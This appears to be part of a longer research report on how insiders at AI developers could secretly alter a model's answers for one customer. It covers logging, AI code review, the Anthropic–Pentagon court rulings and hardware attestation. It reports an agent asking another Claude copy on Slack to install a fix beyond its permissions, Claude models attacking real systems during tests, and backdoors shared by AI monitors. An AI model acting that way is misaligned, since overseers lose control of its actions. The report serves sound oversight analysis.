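The prototype addresses the weight swapping that Banerjee and Aarne worry about. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) likewise bases the project on the concern that very sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training to serve their own ends. The prototype would not catch the line in the bank's prompt, and neither would a checksum of the weights.

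Banerjee and Aarne's priorities leave a similar gap. They consider poisoned training data the main threat because other ways of tampering with weights are easier to detect. For example, directly damaging the weights makes the model noticeably worse than its saved copies. Their definition of integrity includes the systems that run the model, but the attacks they analyse in detail don't include changing one customer's prompt. Such a change is usually too small to threaten national security and requires no theft, so neither framework covers it in much detail.

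### Conversations that nobody keeps

A log of production changes shows what somebody did to the bank's settings. An investigator needs the conversations to find out what the chatbot then told the bank's staff. Many businesses forbid the developer to keep them, for good reasons such as protecting medical confidentiality or trade secrets. Under a zero-retention agreement, the altered answers disappear from the developer's systems soon after the customer receives them.

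Anthropic offers zero retention to many customers but says that offering it to all of them would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. It finished an internal report on the problem in March 2026. In May it decided not to set a public goal, and said it was working on better retention practices for certain future models. Anthropic is concerned here about customers who misuse Claude, but the lack of records would also make it harder to investigate an employee who misused a customer's account.

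Storing every conversation creates a privacy risk, because insiders can read what is stored. As of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI said that staff could see conversations only for limited purposes, such as investigating abuse or handling feedback, though OpenAI also used many consumers' chats to improve its models unless they opted out. Google told Gemini users that human reviewers read some chats and that it could keep those chats for up to three years. Meta's terms allowed both people and software to review conversations with its AI. These self-reported rules cover who may read an answer, but a person might be able to alter an answer without having permission to read it.

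The customer can avoid most of the conflict by keeping its own copies. If the bank saves every question and answer with the time and request number, it has evidence of what it received, and the developer doesn't have to store any readable text. The developer can record which prompt, settings, adapter and weights it used for each request number, which reveals nothing about the conversation. An investigator could then match the two sets of records by request number. Both sides would have to cooperate, and the bank would have to set this up before it suspected anything.

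Records are also useless if nobody reads them. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a critic's inference, but the dates show that Anthropic had the evidence for months before reading it.

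Another case involved contractors who label data for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few of them exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models, including one of the company's most capable, outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors did not reach customer data or take any weights.

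The same article describes a failure closer to a targeted change. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for conversations on contractors' platforms, and the company had to correct an earlier assessment that rated the risk as very low. So one class of users had different safeguards from the ones the company thought it was applying. There is no sign that anybody did this maliciously. But a developer that can be wrong about the settings behind 133 million conversations could easily overlook a setting for one bank.

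### Changes that no person wrote

The process described above starts with a named author, which at Anthropic is now usually Claude. Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude produces about 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. Its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. Human reviewers could not keep up, so several AI agents now check each proposed change, and Anthropic reserves human review for code that is regulated or truly critical.

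All of this is Anthropic's own account. Clinton says that some entire codebases still require strict human approval, that the company logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and that people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. New AI reviewers can only comment on changes until they have proved reliable, and staff test them by trying to insert malicious changes. The AI reviewers now leave substantive comments on 54% of changes, up from 16%. Anthropic estimates that they would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

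These are serious controls, but Clinton lists three threats they are designed for: an agent that an attacker has compromised or misled, poisoned software from outside, and ordinary security flaws. The list doesn't include a dishonest employee. A targeted change may look quite different from a bug to a reviewer, because software that recommends an investment fund to one bank works as its author intended and has no security flaw.

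Separation of duties is also harder to maintain when an AI writes the code. Clinton writes that engineers now concentrate on directing the work, "setting intent, and owning final approval". If the engineer who tells Claude to write a change can also approve it, the log will show two names even though only one person made a decision. To keep the two-person rule, a company has to treat whoever gave the instruction as the author and have someone else approve the result. Clinton doesn't say whether Anthropic does this, but he does say that at the planning stage, teams may approve their own projects if Claude rates them as low risk.

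Using several AI reviewers helps only as far as they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 20% of harmful changes, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8%. If they all miss the same ones, the figure is still 20%. Clinton argues that Anthropic's agents don't share blind spots because each has a narrow task and its own context. That should reduce the overlap, but agents that run on the same model may still share some weaknesses. The reviewers and the AI that wrote the change could also share a backdoor if someone trained one into the weights, and Forethought warns that an attacker might be able to take over monitoring models this way.

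Having people review a sample of changes provides a more independent check. Clinton doesn't give the size of the sample, but if it were 5%, a single harmful change would have a 5% chance of being read by a person, and an engineer who made ten would have about a 40% chance of having at least one read. Weighting the sample by risk improves these odds if the company counts changes that affect one customer as risky. Otherwise, a one-line edit to a prompt might look low-risk and be sampled less often.

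An agent at Anthropic has already tried to get around its limits. The company uses it to investigate faults, and it can read logs, write documents and post messages but can't install a fix. After an upgrade to the underlying model, the agent contacted another copy of Claude on Slack, the workplace messaging service, and asked it to install a fix. A human reviewer stopped it. Clinton concluded that a company has to consider which other agents an agent can reach, as well as what it can do directly. A company also has to consider which agents its staff can reach, because an engineer without permission to edit a prompt may be able to ask an agent that has permission.

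In its February assessment, Anthropic found that some of its Claude models already had enough access and independence to make sabotage by them a reasonable concern, though it judged that they would not carry out anything catastrophic. An altered answer to a customer might therefore have no human culprit. In that case, the log would have to show which agent made the change, who instructed it, and what it had read beforehand.

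### Rules for the model itself

Another possible safeguard is to train the model to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents about how their models should behave, and both limit what even the company is supposed to do.

In the constitution it published for Claude in early 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, concentrate power illegitimately. It also asks Claude to be sceptical of unverified claims that a message comes from the company, and to stop helping if it has strong evidence that somebody at Anthropic is training it without authorisation. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not turn it against its users' basic interests. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to stop its own official channels from misusing Claude, but does not explain in the document how they work.

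OpenAI's Model Spec is more explicit about hidden instructions. In the versions published in late 2025, OpenAI promised users of its consumer products transparency about the important rules behind the model's behaviour, and said it would disclose more when it adapted that behaviour significantly, for example through system messages. Personalisation was supposed to override only the document's lowest-ranking rules, and even OpenAI's own system messages were not supposed to override the highest-ranking ones. OpenAI encouraged businesses that use its API to follow the same principles but did not require it. An employee who secretly told ChatGPT to favour a fund would clearly break these promises, but a company that had bought API access would have a weaker claim if the same were done to it.

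Neither document lists all the instructions a model receives. Anthropic says it may train Claude with additional guidelines that it doesn't publish, provided they are consistent with the constitution. It promises to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. For a time, it checked a representative sample of its later-stage training data against the constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. Stopping was a reasonable use of resources if the reviews are good, but it removed a second check on the part of training that Banerjee and Aarne think insiders are best placed to poison.

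A model can refuse an improper instruction only if it recognises it as improper. Claude's training would probably lead it to refuse "Tell the bank's clients lies about this fund". But "Where suitable, mention this fund first" looks like a normal request from a business that sells investments, and Claude can't tell whether the bank wrote it or an engineer added it. If the engineer uses an adapter to change the weights, the altered model may no longer refuse instructions that the original would have refused.

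## What the courts found in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Most public information about developers' internal controls comes from the developers themselves, and outsiders have rarely had the chance to contradict it. Anthropic's lawsuits against the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, are an exception. Department officials claimed that Anthropic could change how Claude behaved for one customer, the US military. Anthropic denied this in sworn statements, which the government's lawyers had a strong incentive to disprove.

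The dispute began over contract terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national security customers. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27, 2026, to agree. When it refused, he announced that he was having it designated a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. The formal designations followed on March 3, under two laws.

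### The allegation and the sworn reply

The Department's technical case was a four-page March 2 memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The Department's rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during military operations if it felt the military had crossed one of its red lines. He warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and called the model a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He didn't explain how Anthropic would reach a model running on military systems. In a court declaration on March 17, he went further and called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut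 it off before or during an operation.

Some of his evidence was about Anthropic's attitude. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Having to ask permission would be a contract problem, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic could switch Claude off. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Nothing in the record showed that the executive had tried to stop the operation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department that the company had no objection to that use.

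Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered the technical claims in a sworn declaration. He said that Anthropic's only role in deploying Claude on the Department's systems was to provide the model, either to the Department or to one of its main contractors. After that, he said, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the model, or see the military's prompts.

Ramasamy also said that a deployed model was static and could not degrade or change on its own. Anthropic could not patch it like ordinary software and would have to train a new model to replace it. The new model would first have to pass the Department's tests and get its approval.

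Both the Department and outside cloud companies tested each new model before approval. They gave it prompts that resembled real work, then compared its answers with established baselines and human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, though it responded to the Department's feedback and requests.

Claude Gov also lacked some of the commercial model's safeguards, including those that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene as it happens. It had only a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt. The monitor could not affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Once the model was installed, Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its two remaining bans, which were promises in a contract.

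### What the California court found about access

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, 2026. She wrote that the company "undisputedly lacks" access to its technology once that technology is in a national security system. The government had offered no evidence that Anthropic could affect a deployed model during an operation, and she treated this as a concession that the fear was "entirely unfounded".

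Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which lets a judge rule without a trial when the two sides don't genuinely dispute the important facts. She accepted Anthropic's account because the government had not rebutted it, and she did not send experts to inspect the Pentagon's systems or choose between rival engineers. For the claim that the designation broke administrative law, she used Ramasamy's declaration only as background on the technology and wrote that her conclusion did not depend on it.

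This is still much better evidence than a company's description of itself on its website. The Department and its contractors ran the systems, so they were well placed to find a connection that gave Anthropic access. Michael mentioned an audit of the existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government never claimed the audit had found any wrongdoing. The government's own lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in their arguments.

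However, Lin's finding covers only Anthropic. In this deployment, people at the Department, its contractors and the cloud companies administer the machines that run Claude Gov. A dishonest administrator might be able to change a prompt or redirect a request, but nobody in the case had a reason to raise this possibility.

### From live interference to a poisoned update

The government soon changed its argument. In a second declaration, on March 24, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic would interfere during an operation and discussed only the risk from updates to the model. By the final written arguments in California, government lawyers said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly alter a new version of Claude before delivery so that it followed the company's moral and policy judgments instead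 of the Department's.

The government also revised its case in the other lawsuit, before the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a May 12 letter in which government lawyers updated statements in their brief and a declaration. Anthropic then argued that the Department had "abandoned" part of its case, according to MLex's *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says*.

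Lin treated the shift as one sign that the official reasons were a pretext for punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Officials' interest in Anthropic's software was another sign, since they would probably not have wanted more of it if they had feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, on the grounds that it was essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a contract. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in several sensitive areas.

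But whether a vendor could poison an update does not depend on the government's motives. Michael's original memorandum had already mentioned the possibility of an "unapproved, vendor-side modification", although he gave it less emphasis. Ramasamy said that Anthropic could not touch a model after delivery, but that does not rule out a poisoned update, because Anthropic trains the model and decides what goes into it before delivering it.

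A poisoned version of Claude Gov would also affect only national security users, because its weights are separate from the ones other customers share. Ordinary businesses wouldn't be using the same model, so they would have no chance to notice something odd.

Lin answered the new argument by noting that the government had offered no evidence that existing tests were inadequate for the models already in use. For future models, the Department controlled when to deploy them and could wait. She also noted that many software vendors could try to slip an unwanted function into an update, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Only the Department's loss of trust set Anthropic apart. Lin found no "articulable basis" for thinking that a company that had argued openly for its restrictions would turn to sabotage.

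Her answer about trust concerned Anthropic acting as a company. The government feared that Anthropic's leaders would impose their views on the military, and months of emails between Amodei and Michael were good evidence about those leaders. The emails can't be used to judge the risk that an engineer would secretly alter Claude Gov's training. The Department would depend first on Anthropic's internal controls, and then on its own tests, for protection against such an engineer.

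### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, 2026, when it upheld the second designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Their argument is strong partly because it would hold even if everything Ramasamy said were true.

Katsas wrote that Anthropic, by its own admission, "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent it from doing certain tasks. The Department therefore "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work that the Department considered necessary and the contract allowed. The Associated Press quoted these passages in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, published by myMotherLode. Katsas's reasoning is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy on an installed model,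 because a developer can train a model to refuse something before handing it over.

This argument is stronger because a deployed model is static. If Anthropic can't patch an installed model, every improvement has to arrive as a new model trained by Anthropic. The Department can reject the new model, but it would then have to keep using an ageing one while other countries' militaries got better ones. A customer that needs new versions therefore has to keep trusting the developer, even if it completely controls the machines.

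A developer could also cause harm without intending to, because a restriction that seems sensible in training might make the model refuse in a situation that nobody had tested. Katsas called this a "deeply sobering prospect", in which "overly constrained AI models" shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, he had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

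Finally, the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that, as a matter of law, the definition of a supply chain risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Department therefore did not have to show that anyone at Anthropic was plotting against it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, had criticised Lin's order on similar grounds, arguing that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

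This is a good reason for a military to buy its AI from somebody else, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic might change Claude secretly. Anthropic had told the Department which uses it objected to and why. Users can usually see when a model refuses a task, but they may not notice when an intelligence summary is subtly biased. Katsas's concern about unpredictable models also applies to every developer whose model the Department can't fully understand.

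Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that would justify a blacklisting, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The openness she described matters to customers because they can plan around a restriction or choose a different supplier only if they know it exists.

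### Why two laws produced two outcomes

Hegseth had used two laws that define supply chain risk differently. Lin ruled on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which the Department uses when it buys sensitive information systems. That section covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Lin read this as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", which do not include an open argument about contract terms.

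The D.C. Circuit ruled on section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Companies excluded under that law have 60 days to take their case straight to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). This is why Anthropic had to fight in two courts simultaneously. Section 4713's definition of supply chain risk includes the words "otherwise manipulate", which the majority took to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A developer that deliberately trains a model to refuse certain tasks could fit that description without being hostile or secretive.

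| Question | California court, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Could Anthropic change an installed model? | No, on undisputed evidence | Relied on Anthropic's influence over the model's design |
| Did the Department have a good reason to see a risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the law require sabotage or a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
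| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Only the first row is about what Anthropic could technically do to a model in use, and the D.C. Circuit's reported reasoning doesn't contradict Lin on that point. The answers in the other rows depend on how much a court should defer to the military and what Congress meant by a few words.

The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions, but the wording of the two laws doesn't explain every difference between the rulings. Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights to free speech and due process, and the majority rejected both claims. They also disagreed about whether the Department's failure to follow required procedures could have affected Hegseth's decision. Lin thought he might have changed his mind if he had been better informed. The majority considered the lapses harmless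 because, in its view, hearing from Anthropic first would not have made a difference.

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in their work for the Department. The ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the federal government.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit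 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Anthropic's petition concerns the meaning of the law, the Department's procedures and the company's rights, so a win would not change the evidence about access to Claude Gov.

### Whether testing before approval could find a backdoor

Lin found that the government had offered no evidence that the Department's tests would miss a backdoor. That was enough to decide the case, but it leaves open whether the tests would catch one.

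The tests that Ramasamy described should be good at finding obvious problems. If Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse a common military task, testers who asked it to do that task would probably find out. They might also notice if the model had become generally less accurate. A backdoor is much harder to find by questioning the model, as Lamerton and Roger's failed audits showed.

The Department's testers also have far fewer chances to trigger a backdoor than its users do. Suppose the triggering condition appears in one out of 100,000 realistic prompts, and the testers try 5,000 of them. They have only about a 5% chance of seeing the condition at all. If the military then sends the model a million prompts, the condition should appear about ten times. These numbers are made up, but customers normally use a model much more than they test it.

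Comparing the new model with the old one gives testers limited help because a new version is supposed to answer differently. They would have to find a few malicious differences among many harmless ones.

Controlling when a model changes gives the Department more protection. It can keep an old version while it tests a new one, and go back if something seems wrong. The installed weights also stay the same, so if an analyst gets a strange answer, investigators can repeat the prompt on the same model with the same settings. Nobody at Anthropic can remove a backdoor in the meantime.

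### Why these findings don't cover the ordinary hosted service

A business that buys Claude directly from Anthropic gets few of these protections. The weights still don't change between releases, but Anthropic runs the rest of the system, and its staff can make changes without the customer testing and approving them first.

Lin's order includes a small example of Anthropic helping to change what one customer could get from Claude, for a good reason and with that customer's knowledge. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. Lin saw no evidence that anyone had introduced the restrictions maliciously, or that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved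 the problem. Her order doesn't specify whether Anthropic and its partners changed a filter, the instructions or the choice of model.

Whether an Anthropic insider could secretly change Claude's answers therefore depends heavily on the deployment. According to the evidence in the California case, neither an engineer, a small group, nor the whole company could alter an installed copy of Claude Gov. They would have to alter a future version and get it through the Department's tests. On Anthropic's own service, an engineer might need only permission to edit a prompt and a way past the company's internal review. Amazon Bedrock falls in between, because it keeps Anthropic's staff out but leaves the customer dependent on AWS.

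## Hardware proof of which software and model are running

Since the South Africa incident, xAI has published system prompts, but an engineer could edit the text on the servers without changing the published copies. Customers who want to know which text shaped their answers need evidence from the server itself that its administrators can't forge. Chip makers have built a tool for this, called attestation. Apple, Google and Meta already use it in some of their AI services, mainly to protect privacy, but it can also limit who can change an answer.

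### What published prompts leave out

xAI keeps its prompts on GitHub, which preserves earlier versions of a file, so readers can see what changed and when. Anthropic publishes dated prompts for its Claude apps. These don't cover the API or Claude Code, so they would not have shown Claude Code's decoy tool definitions. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, but it isn't the text that ChatGPT reads.

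None of these documents shows what the serving system adds for a particular account, such as stored memories or extra instructions turned on by a feature flag. They also don't show which adapters, filters and routing rules the system applies.

A customer could ask the chatbot to recite its prompt and compare the result with the published one. An unfamiliar line would be a reason to complain, but a match proves little, because models misquote their prompts and can follow an instruction to keep part of them private. Publishing the prompt still makes a company easier to hold to account, because if a leak later reveals a different prompt, the company can't easily claim that it was the standard one.

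### How a machine proves what it has loaded

Attestation starts with a hash, a more secure kind of checksum. With SHA-256, a widely used method, "hello" gives a code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter changes the whole code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same code.

When a server starts, a security chip or a protected part of the processor calculates a hash of each piece of software before it runs. It combines these into a running value, called the measurement:

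new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the next component)

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so changing any component changes the final measurement. Software that loads later can add to the measurement but can't return it to an earlier value.

The chip then signs the measurement with a private key that never leaves the hardware. The manufacturer has certified the matching public key, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The signed statement also contains a public key belonging to the software the chip has just measured. Without the software's key in the statement, an operator could show customers a statement from a machine running unaltered software and then send their questions to a different machine.

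Finally, the customer's device checks the signature and looks for the measurement on a list of approved software. If it finds a match, it encrypts the question so that only the measured software can read it. Otherwise, it sends nothing. Apple builds this check into its phones and computers. The device can refuse unapproved software before it receives any altered answers, whereas a statistical test needs altered answers to detect a change.

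### An edit that changes the measurement, and one that doesn't

Suppose the bank from the earlier example uses a chatbot on attested servers, and an engineer wants to add the line "Where suitable, mention this fund first" to the chatbot's prompt. If the prompt is a file inside the package that the chip measures, the edit changes the file's hash and therefore the final measurement. The new measurement isn't on the approved list, so the bank's computers don't send any questions. The engineer would need the company to approve the altered package, and if the list is public, outsiders would see the new entry.

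Now suppose the measured package contains a program that looks up each account's prompt in a database, and the engineer edits the bank's entry. The measurement covers the program but not the prompts it fetches, so the measurement still matches, and every signature is genuine. The bank's computers therefore send their questions, and the chatbot recommends the fund.

Real systems can leave out even more. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a level of protection in which the hardware measures a virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer) but not the applications inside it. Many virtual machines may produce the same measurement even if they run different applications. A customer who hears only that a service uses "confidential computing" therefore knows very little about which changes the hardware check would detect.

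A service could close the gap by letting the customer's device supply the entire prompt and running a measured program that can't add to it. Or the program could return a signed hash of the complete text it gave the model, and the bank could compare this with a hash of the prompt it had approved. Either method gets harder as the developer adds memory, search results and safety instructions, because the correct text then changes with every question.

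### A public list of approved software

If the developer controlled the approved list and kept it private, it could give one customer's devices a version with an extra entry. Keeping the list in an append-only log makes this much harder, because the operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without leaving evidence.

Such logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash represents the whole log. To confirm that a measurement is in a log with a million entries, a device needs only about 20 hashes, because about 20 rounds of pairing reduce a million hashes to one. If the operator alters an old entry, the root changes.

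However, a dishonest operator could keep two logs and sign one root for the bank and another for everybody else. To detect this, customers or independent monitors have to compare the roots they receive. If the roots agree, the operator has offered everyone the same list.

Google uses a public ledger in this way for its Android apps released after May 1, 2026, and says that any attempt to deploy a "one-off" version of an app will be detectable. A one-off version for one person is much like a targeted change to a chatbot, but the ledger covers the software on the phone, not the answers it gets from Google's servers.

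Even if everyone has the same list of programs, an operator can run different ones for different customers. Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a demonstration of this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*. They were studying Apple Reference Image, which sends a photograph's raw data to Apple's Private Cloud Compute to produce a picture that viewers can trace to a real camera. They asked whether attestation would rule out a server program that secretly learned from people's photographs.

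The researchers used their own test servers, which imitated only the relevant parts of Apple's system, and put two programs on the approved list. The client accepted both programs, and they returned identical files for 27 photographs. But one program also kept about 48 kilobytes of data from its calculations, enough to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph almost perfectly.

The test was bound to succeed in one respect because the researchers had approved both programs themselves, and they stress that it isn't evidence that Apple trains on people's photographs. But the test does show that attestation identifies a program without establishing what the program does. An approved program could contain a rule that treats the bank differently, and the measurement would be the same for every customer. The rule would still be part of the recorded program, so outsiders could find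 it if they could inspect that program.

### Making one customer hard to single out

An operator can't easily steer a customer to an altered server without recognising that customer. Apple's non-targetability requirement for Private Cloud Compute is based on this idea. Requests carry no information that identifies the user outside the encrypted part, and they pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's internet address. Apple's load balancer then selects a small group of servers without information about whose device it is, and the device encrypts the request for those servers only.

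Apple still has to confirm that the device is entitled to use the service, and it does this with blind signatures. The service checks the device and signs a token without seeing the token's number. When the token comes back with a question, the service can verify its own signature but can't tell which device it signed the token for.

If requests go to servers at random, somebody who has altered 1% of the servers will change about 1% of the bank's answers and about 1% of everyone else's. To change half of the bank's answers, they would have to change about half of everyone else's too, and many more people could notice.

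Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, checked how well the live service matched this design. They took apart the software on Apple's devices and experimented with the tokens. The devices did use the protocol that Apple had published, but the researchers found several departures from it:

- The service accepted some "one-time" tokens between two and five times.
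- The service accepted mismatched tokens from two different computers, although Apple's documentation said it checked that one kind of token derived from the other.
- A hidden value could link several requests from the same device to each other, though only the server that processed a request received everything needed to do this.
- The service accepted a token after the researchers had wiped its signature, even though the published source code contained a check for this.

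None of these faults let the researchers identify a user or change anyone's answers. But because of the missing signature check, someone who had only read the public source code would have been wrong about what the servers were doing. The researchers also found that answers did not depend on a user's earlier requests, and that the same model served all their experiments between December 2025 and early March 2026.

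Even when the sender is hidden, an approved program or a backdoor can still react to a question that mentions the bank by name. A business also usually wants features that identify it, such as its own document store, adapter or safety settings. Apple's design therefore suits phone users with separate questions better than a bank with a permanent account.

### Apple, Google and Meta

Apple promises to keep a public log of the measurements of all code that runs on Private Cloud Compute. The service's model files get the same protection against tampering as the operating system. The user's device sends the prompt along with the choice of model and settings, so an employee has less opportunity to insert text on the way than in an ordinary hosted service.

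Outsiders can inspect much of Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Apple offers rewards for finding flaws, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, and researchers can run a slightly modified copy of the server software on a Mac. But Apple may take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software. A malicious release could therefore serve customers for weeks before outsiders could inspect it, though Apple could not erase the evidence later.

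Apple also publishes only part of the source code. Dittmar and colleagues point out that researchers can't compile it themselves and confirm that they get the same programs Apple runs, so they have to analyse the finished programs, which is slow and difficult. Apple's security guide has a chapter on properties that can be changed while a server is running, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. It would matter to the bank whether any of these properties could add text to a prompt.

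Apple said in June 2026 that it would phase in the full set of protections in Google's data centres during a summer preview. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. Google Cloud says the two companies built an open-source version of the software that manages these machines so others can inspect it.

Google's Private AI Compute requires more trust in Google, because Google's own systems check its servers on the customer's behalf. A phone checks that the server can use a particular key, which Google keeps in an internal key store, but does not examine the hardware's signed statement directly. Borg Prime, the central system that assigns work across Google's data centres, verifies the server's attestation and gives it permission to use the key.

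Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design, and ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on it. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that users get a high level of protection from malicious insiders. A rogue administrator could not read private data even with deep access to many servers. But they wrote that Google could expose the data if it chose to "as a whole organization", for example by making Borg Prime approve a modified server. Google could presumably use the same approval to admit a server that changed the answers.

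Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) claims protection against "any single or coordinated insider access", but the consultants' review says only that Google's procedures prevent a single insider from compromising the central components. Several employees who ran Borg Prime together might be able to do more than one acting alone.

Google publishes hashes of its server programs in a ledger, but at the time of the review, only Google and auditors it had given internal access could verify that those programs were running. Anderson and colleagues couldn't tell whether some programs depended on configuration files that the ledger did not track. They recommended adding any such files to the ledger, since an untracked file could work like the database in the bank example. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in future releases.

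| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the hardware's statement | The user's device | Google's internal systems |
| Server software | Measurements of all code in a public log | Hashes of server programs in a public ledger |
| Weights | Same protection against tampering as the operating system | Published hashes cover programs, with no mention of weights |
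| Prompts | The device sends a prompt with each request, but servers also have changeable settings | Some configuration may be outside the log |
| Outside inspection | Independent researchers, with tools from Apple | NCC Group, hired by Google |

The accounting firm Ernst & Young also examined Apple's claims about its controls over the system that sets up Private Cloud Compute servers, from May 2025 to April 2026, for a report that Apple published (Apple, 2026). The examination concerns Apple's procedures, so it complements the technical checks but doesn't replace them.

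Meta's Private Processing handles AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. It has a non-targetability requirement much like Apple's, and it uses an outside relay and anonymous credentials to hide who is asking. The app compares the server's measurement with a log held by a third party. As with the other two systems, a match proves which instructions the model received only if those instructions are part of the measured software.

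None of the three was designed to replace an ordinary business chatbot. Google's *Private AI Compute* lists two Pixel phone features as early uses, the suggestion tool Magic Cue and summaries in the Recorder app. Dittmar and colleagues had to build their own chat program for Private Cloud Compute because Apple offered neither a general chatbot nor an API. Apple has since added a section on multi-turn conversations to its guide, so this may be changing.

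The OpenAI and Anthropic documentation described earlier lists request logs, retention settings and model names for customers, but no signed measurement they could check. A bank that buys ChatGPT or Claude in the usual way therefore appears to have no hardware proof of what produced the answers it receives.

### Attacks on the hardware

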